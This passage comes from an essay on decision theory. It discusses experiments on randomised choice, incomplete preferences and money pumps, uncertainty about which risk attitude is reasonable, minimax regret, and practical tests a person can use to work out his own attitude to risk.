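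When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. Mistakes or passing moods could explain that, but 71 percent also changed their answers when they knew they were answering the same question three times in a row. They did this almost only when neither lottery was clearly better, as in a choice between a lottery with a 75 percent chance of 38 tokens and a 25 percent chance of 77, and one with an even chance of 16 or 94. At the end, most of those who had switched said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. In a separate test with stakes ten times as large, half of the participants still switched.

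In some rounds, the students could also pay one token, worth 5 cents, to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29 percent did so at least once. An expected utility maximiser would never pay for this, even when indifferent between the two lotteries, because a mixture of them is never better than the better of the two.

These results are good evidence that people were not being careless, but weaker evidence that their preferences have gaps. A person with complete preferences may also like mixtures, for example if he follows the cautious rule. Agranov and Ortoleva favour an explanation of that kind. They also assume that a person's tastes do not shift between questions.

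Later experiments let people choose how much to mix. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) reports that most participants mixed in most questions, over very wide ranges of values. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) let participants set the probability of receiving 20 euros in a month rather than a smaller sum immediately. The vast majority mixed for at least two of the immediate sums, and they lowered the probability of the delayed payment as the immediate sum grew. That experiment concerns patience, not risk, but such an orderly pattern is hard to explain as mistakes.

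In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026) objects that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. The experiments broadly support this description of people's attitudes, but it is still hard to tell how many people have real gaps in their preferences and how many have complete but unusual ones.

### Choosing inside the gap

If the man is undecided in this sense, he still has to keep the 100 or take the gamble. If he faces the choice only once, he may do either, since neither is worse by any standard he holds. He can decide on other grounds, such as which option is easier to undo or which his family would find easier to live with.

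A series of choices is more dangerous. Suppose he holds 100, and a trader offers him the wealth gamble in exchange. He has no preference, so he agrees. Before anyone tosses the coin, the trader offers him a sure 95 for the gamble. Because 95 is also inside the gap, he again has no preference and agrees. He has now exchanged 100 for 95, which is worse under every candidate.

This is weaker evidence that incomplete preferences are irrational than their critics think. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every swap and will keep paying to do so. The man, however, wants neither of his swaps and was free to decline them, so he lacks a policy for when to decline.

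One policy is to remember what he has given up. After trading 100 for the gamble, he refuses any sure sum below 100. He can't end up with something worse than what he started with, and he doesn't have to pretend to have preferences he lacks. Oddly, a second man with the same preferences who started with the gamble may still accept 95, so two people in the same position can choose differently because of their histories. But neither ends up worse off by his own standards.

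He could also fix a set of weights permanently. The Manolo draft proves that some weighted sum of the utility functions agrees with every preference the person has. If he maximises that sum, he never picks an option when all the utility functions favour another. He also behaves like someone with a single utility function, so no series of swaps can leave him with a sure loss.

This is the same arithmetic as the average-utility rule, but here the man chooses the weights, and no evidence about him could show that 64 percent is more accurate than 55. Under the average-certainty-equivalent rule, he accepts the wealth gamble if the weight on γ = 1 is above 61.5 percent. If he is undecided, he should not fill out more questionnaires to find out whether his weight is above that threshold. He should choose a weight he finds acceptable and keep it, because if it changes between swaps, the trader can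 exploit him again.

### Doubt about which attitude is reasonable

Now suppose the man is sure he would refuse the gamble but wonders whether he is being timid. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) gives doubt about the right degree of risk aversion as one example of uncertainty about value itself. A parent who knows all the facts but still wonders how much a child's autonomy matters has the same kind of uncertainty. In the paper's framework, a person assigns a probability of being correct to each way of valuing options.

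The Paris School of Economics' summary of an earlier version of the paper adds that observation can remove uncertainty about facts but not this kind, so more lists of sure amounts will not help him.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for moral theories. Someone may be unsure whether to judge a policy by its effects on welfare or by whether it respects people's rights. A popular answer is to choose the option with the highest expected value across the theories, which requires comparing values between them. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that such comparisons are possible, and note that they are easier to justify when the theories are of a similar type. The man's comparison is therefore somewhat easier to justify than the moral philosopher's, because γ = 1 and γ = 3 differ only in degree, but he still has to choose a common scale.

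He also has to decide which values to average. Suppose his utility is simply his wealth, and he is unsure whether the neutral risk function r(p) = p or the cautious r(p) = p² is reasonable. He can average the gamble's values under the two attitudes, which gives 106.9, as before. Or he can value the final outcomes and average over outcomes and attitudes together. This second method gives 115 because both attitudes assign the same values to final outcomes. It would give 115 even if he were certain that the cautious attitude was correct, so it is useless for someone unsure how cautious to be.

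Averaging the values of options also has a flaw. In one of the paper's examples, a person is certain that caution is correct but splits his credence equally between two cautious ways of valuing things.

| Option | Value if the first is correct | Value if the second is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sure outcome, worth 4 by the first and 0 by the second | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Even chance of an outcome worth 4 or one worth 0, by both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

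With either option, he has an even chance of ending up with something worth 4 or 0. The average penalises that risk only when it comes from a coin, not when it comes from doubt about value. Dietrich and Jabarian describe an alternative that applies each cautious valuation to the whole spread, whatever its source, which makes both options worth 1. The earlier version of the paper defends this method, with conditions.

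They also prove that all the methods agree if and only if the person is certain that an option's correct value is the expected value of its outcome. If the man takes utility to measure how good an outcome is, and considers only γ = 1 and γ = 3, he doesn't have to choose between the methods, but he does once he takes Buchak's risk functions seriously.

Averaging of any kind is appropriate only if he thinks at least one of the attitudes may be a mistake. He might instead conclude, as most decision theorists would, that γ = 1 and γ = 3 are both reasonable. Then he knows his attitude and has no reason to give it up, so he should refuse the gamble. If he averaged in a bolder attitude that isn't his, he could end up taking a risk he does not want merely because other sensible people would.

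### When the spread is only noise

Someone with a stable risk attitude will still give scattered answers to questions about it, and can easily mistake that scatter for his credences. Suppose nine questions give him nine values of γ, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If the errors are independent, the standard error of his average is 2.4/√9 = 0.8. The spread of the answers reflects the noise in each one, whereas his credences should reflect where his γ is likely to be, given all nine answers.

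The investor in the earlier 20-year example had credences about γ with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and started with 62.5 percent of his savings in shares. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and nothing else changed, the same formula gives 51 percent, and someone certain that γ = 3 holds 50 percent. If he treated noise as real doubt about himself, he would put over a tenth of his savings into shares for no good reason.

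Averaging over the remaining uncertainty hardly changes the answer here, so he might as well use his best estimate. This does not hold if all nine answers share an error, such as a habit of choosing the middle row.

### An average that suits nobody

Under the average-certainty-equivalent rule, the man stakes 49, which is not the best stake for either of his candidate risk attitudes. If one of those attitudes is his, 49 is certain to be the wrong amount, which can look like a decisive objection to averaging.

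The table gives the regret, in certainty equivalents, for three stakes, including the 48 that keeps his largest possible regret smallest.

| Stake | Regret if γ = 1 | Regret if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 48 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 83 | 0 | 7.1 |

By staking 48, he accepts a small mistake to avoid a large one. That is reasonable for someone who can't find out which attitude is his, so the objection fails here. The choice doesn't depend on his credences, so he can make it even if he has none. If his credences strongly favour one attitude, he should move towards the stake that suits that attitude, because staying at 48 would mean accepting a small mistake to avoid a large one that is unlikely.

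The all-or-nothing gamble has no middle option, but he could create one by tossing a coin to decide whether to gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva say such mixtures appeal because they are not too bad for either utility function. Before the toss, the mixture is worth 102.9 if γ = 1 and 95.0 if γ = 3, so his largest possible regret is 5.0, compared with 5.8 if he keeps his money and 9.3 if he gambles. The improvement over keeping his money is slight, and it disappears once the coin lands, because he then has one of the two original options.

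In other decisions, the middle option exists but is poor. Someone torn between a secure job and starting a company could do each half-time, but he would lose his chance of promotion and neglect the company. The objection is right if he averages the hours that each candidate risk preference would have him spend on the company, because that leads him to this plan. If he instead averages the plan's value under each candidate, it scores badly and he rejects it.

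Sometimes the middle seems better than either end, and not just safer. The man may feel that 48 is how much he wants to risk. In that case he has probably left his own attitude off his list of candidates. He would stake 48 if he were sure that γ was about 1.7, so he should add that value to the list.

### Telling which case is yours

The list that Cubitt and colleagues used works well as a test. The man can write out sure amounts from 80 to 115, compare each with the wealth gamble, and allow himself to answer "not sure". He should fill it in again a few weeks later without looking at the first copy. The range in which he is not sure is more informative than the switching point alone, which moves both when people are careless and when they are undecided.

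| What he notices | Likely case | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| He is sure in nearly every row, but the switching point jumps about | Noise | Combine the answers and use the best estimate |
| He is unsure over a wide range, and it stays in the same place | No settled attitude | Follow the firm answers, then reflect or fix weights |
| He has never risked this much and expects experience to tell him how he feels | A settled attitude he does not know | Average, and try a small stake first |
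| He gives the same answer every time but would struggle to defend it | Doubt about what is reasonable | Look for arguments, and keep the attitude if it survives them |
| His answer follows his mood or his stage of life | A changing attitude | Decide which self should count |

The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart. It may help to imagine a complete record of everything he has ever chosen and felt. Credences make sense if he thinks the record would show his attitude to risk, because he then believes he has one that he hasn't yet discovered. They don't make sense if he thinks he would still have to make up his mind after reading it all. He can be wrong about this, and he may be partly in both positions.

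His firm answers are useful in either case, because they give a better list of candidates than two round numbers. Suppose he is sure that he prefers the gamble to 93 or less, and that he prefers 104 or more to the gamble. With power utility, his candidates for γ then run from about 1.2 to 2.6, and the stakes worth considering run from 31 to 69.

An undecided man can also settle the question by reflection. The figures 70, 100 and 160 mean little until he works out what he would do with each. Perhaps with 100 he could buy a small flat this year. With 70 he would have to rent for another four years, and with 160 he could buy a larger flat and work fewer hours. He can then imagine a gamble between the larger flat and four more years of renting, and ask what chance of the larger flat would make the gamble just as good as having the small flat for certain. An answer of 43 percent corresponds to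 γ = 1 and an answer of 63 percent to γ = 3.

Suppose he thinks it over and decides on 55 percent. The wealth gamble offers only 50 percent, so he refuses it. His answer implies a γ of about 2.2, which he can test against other choices. With that γ, he would prefer a sure 90 to a coin flip between 50 and any other sum, however large. If he can't accept that, either 55 percent is too high or the power formula doesn't fit him over such a wide range. He can go back and forth between the choice and its implications until he accepts both.

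There is little direct evidence that this works. Repetition did not narrow the ranges in the Nottingham experiment, but those participants were valuing small cash prizes and had no practical details like flats or working hours to consider. The man can check his result by asking himself again in a few months. If he still says something near 55 percent, for the same reasons, he now has a risk attitude, and it makes no practical difference whether he discovered it or made it up. If the number has changed substantially, he can fix his weights or choose a stake in the middle, and stop looking for a true risk attitude that may not exist.
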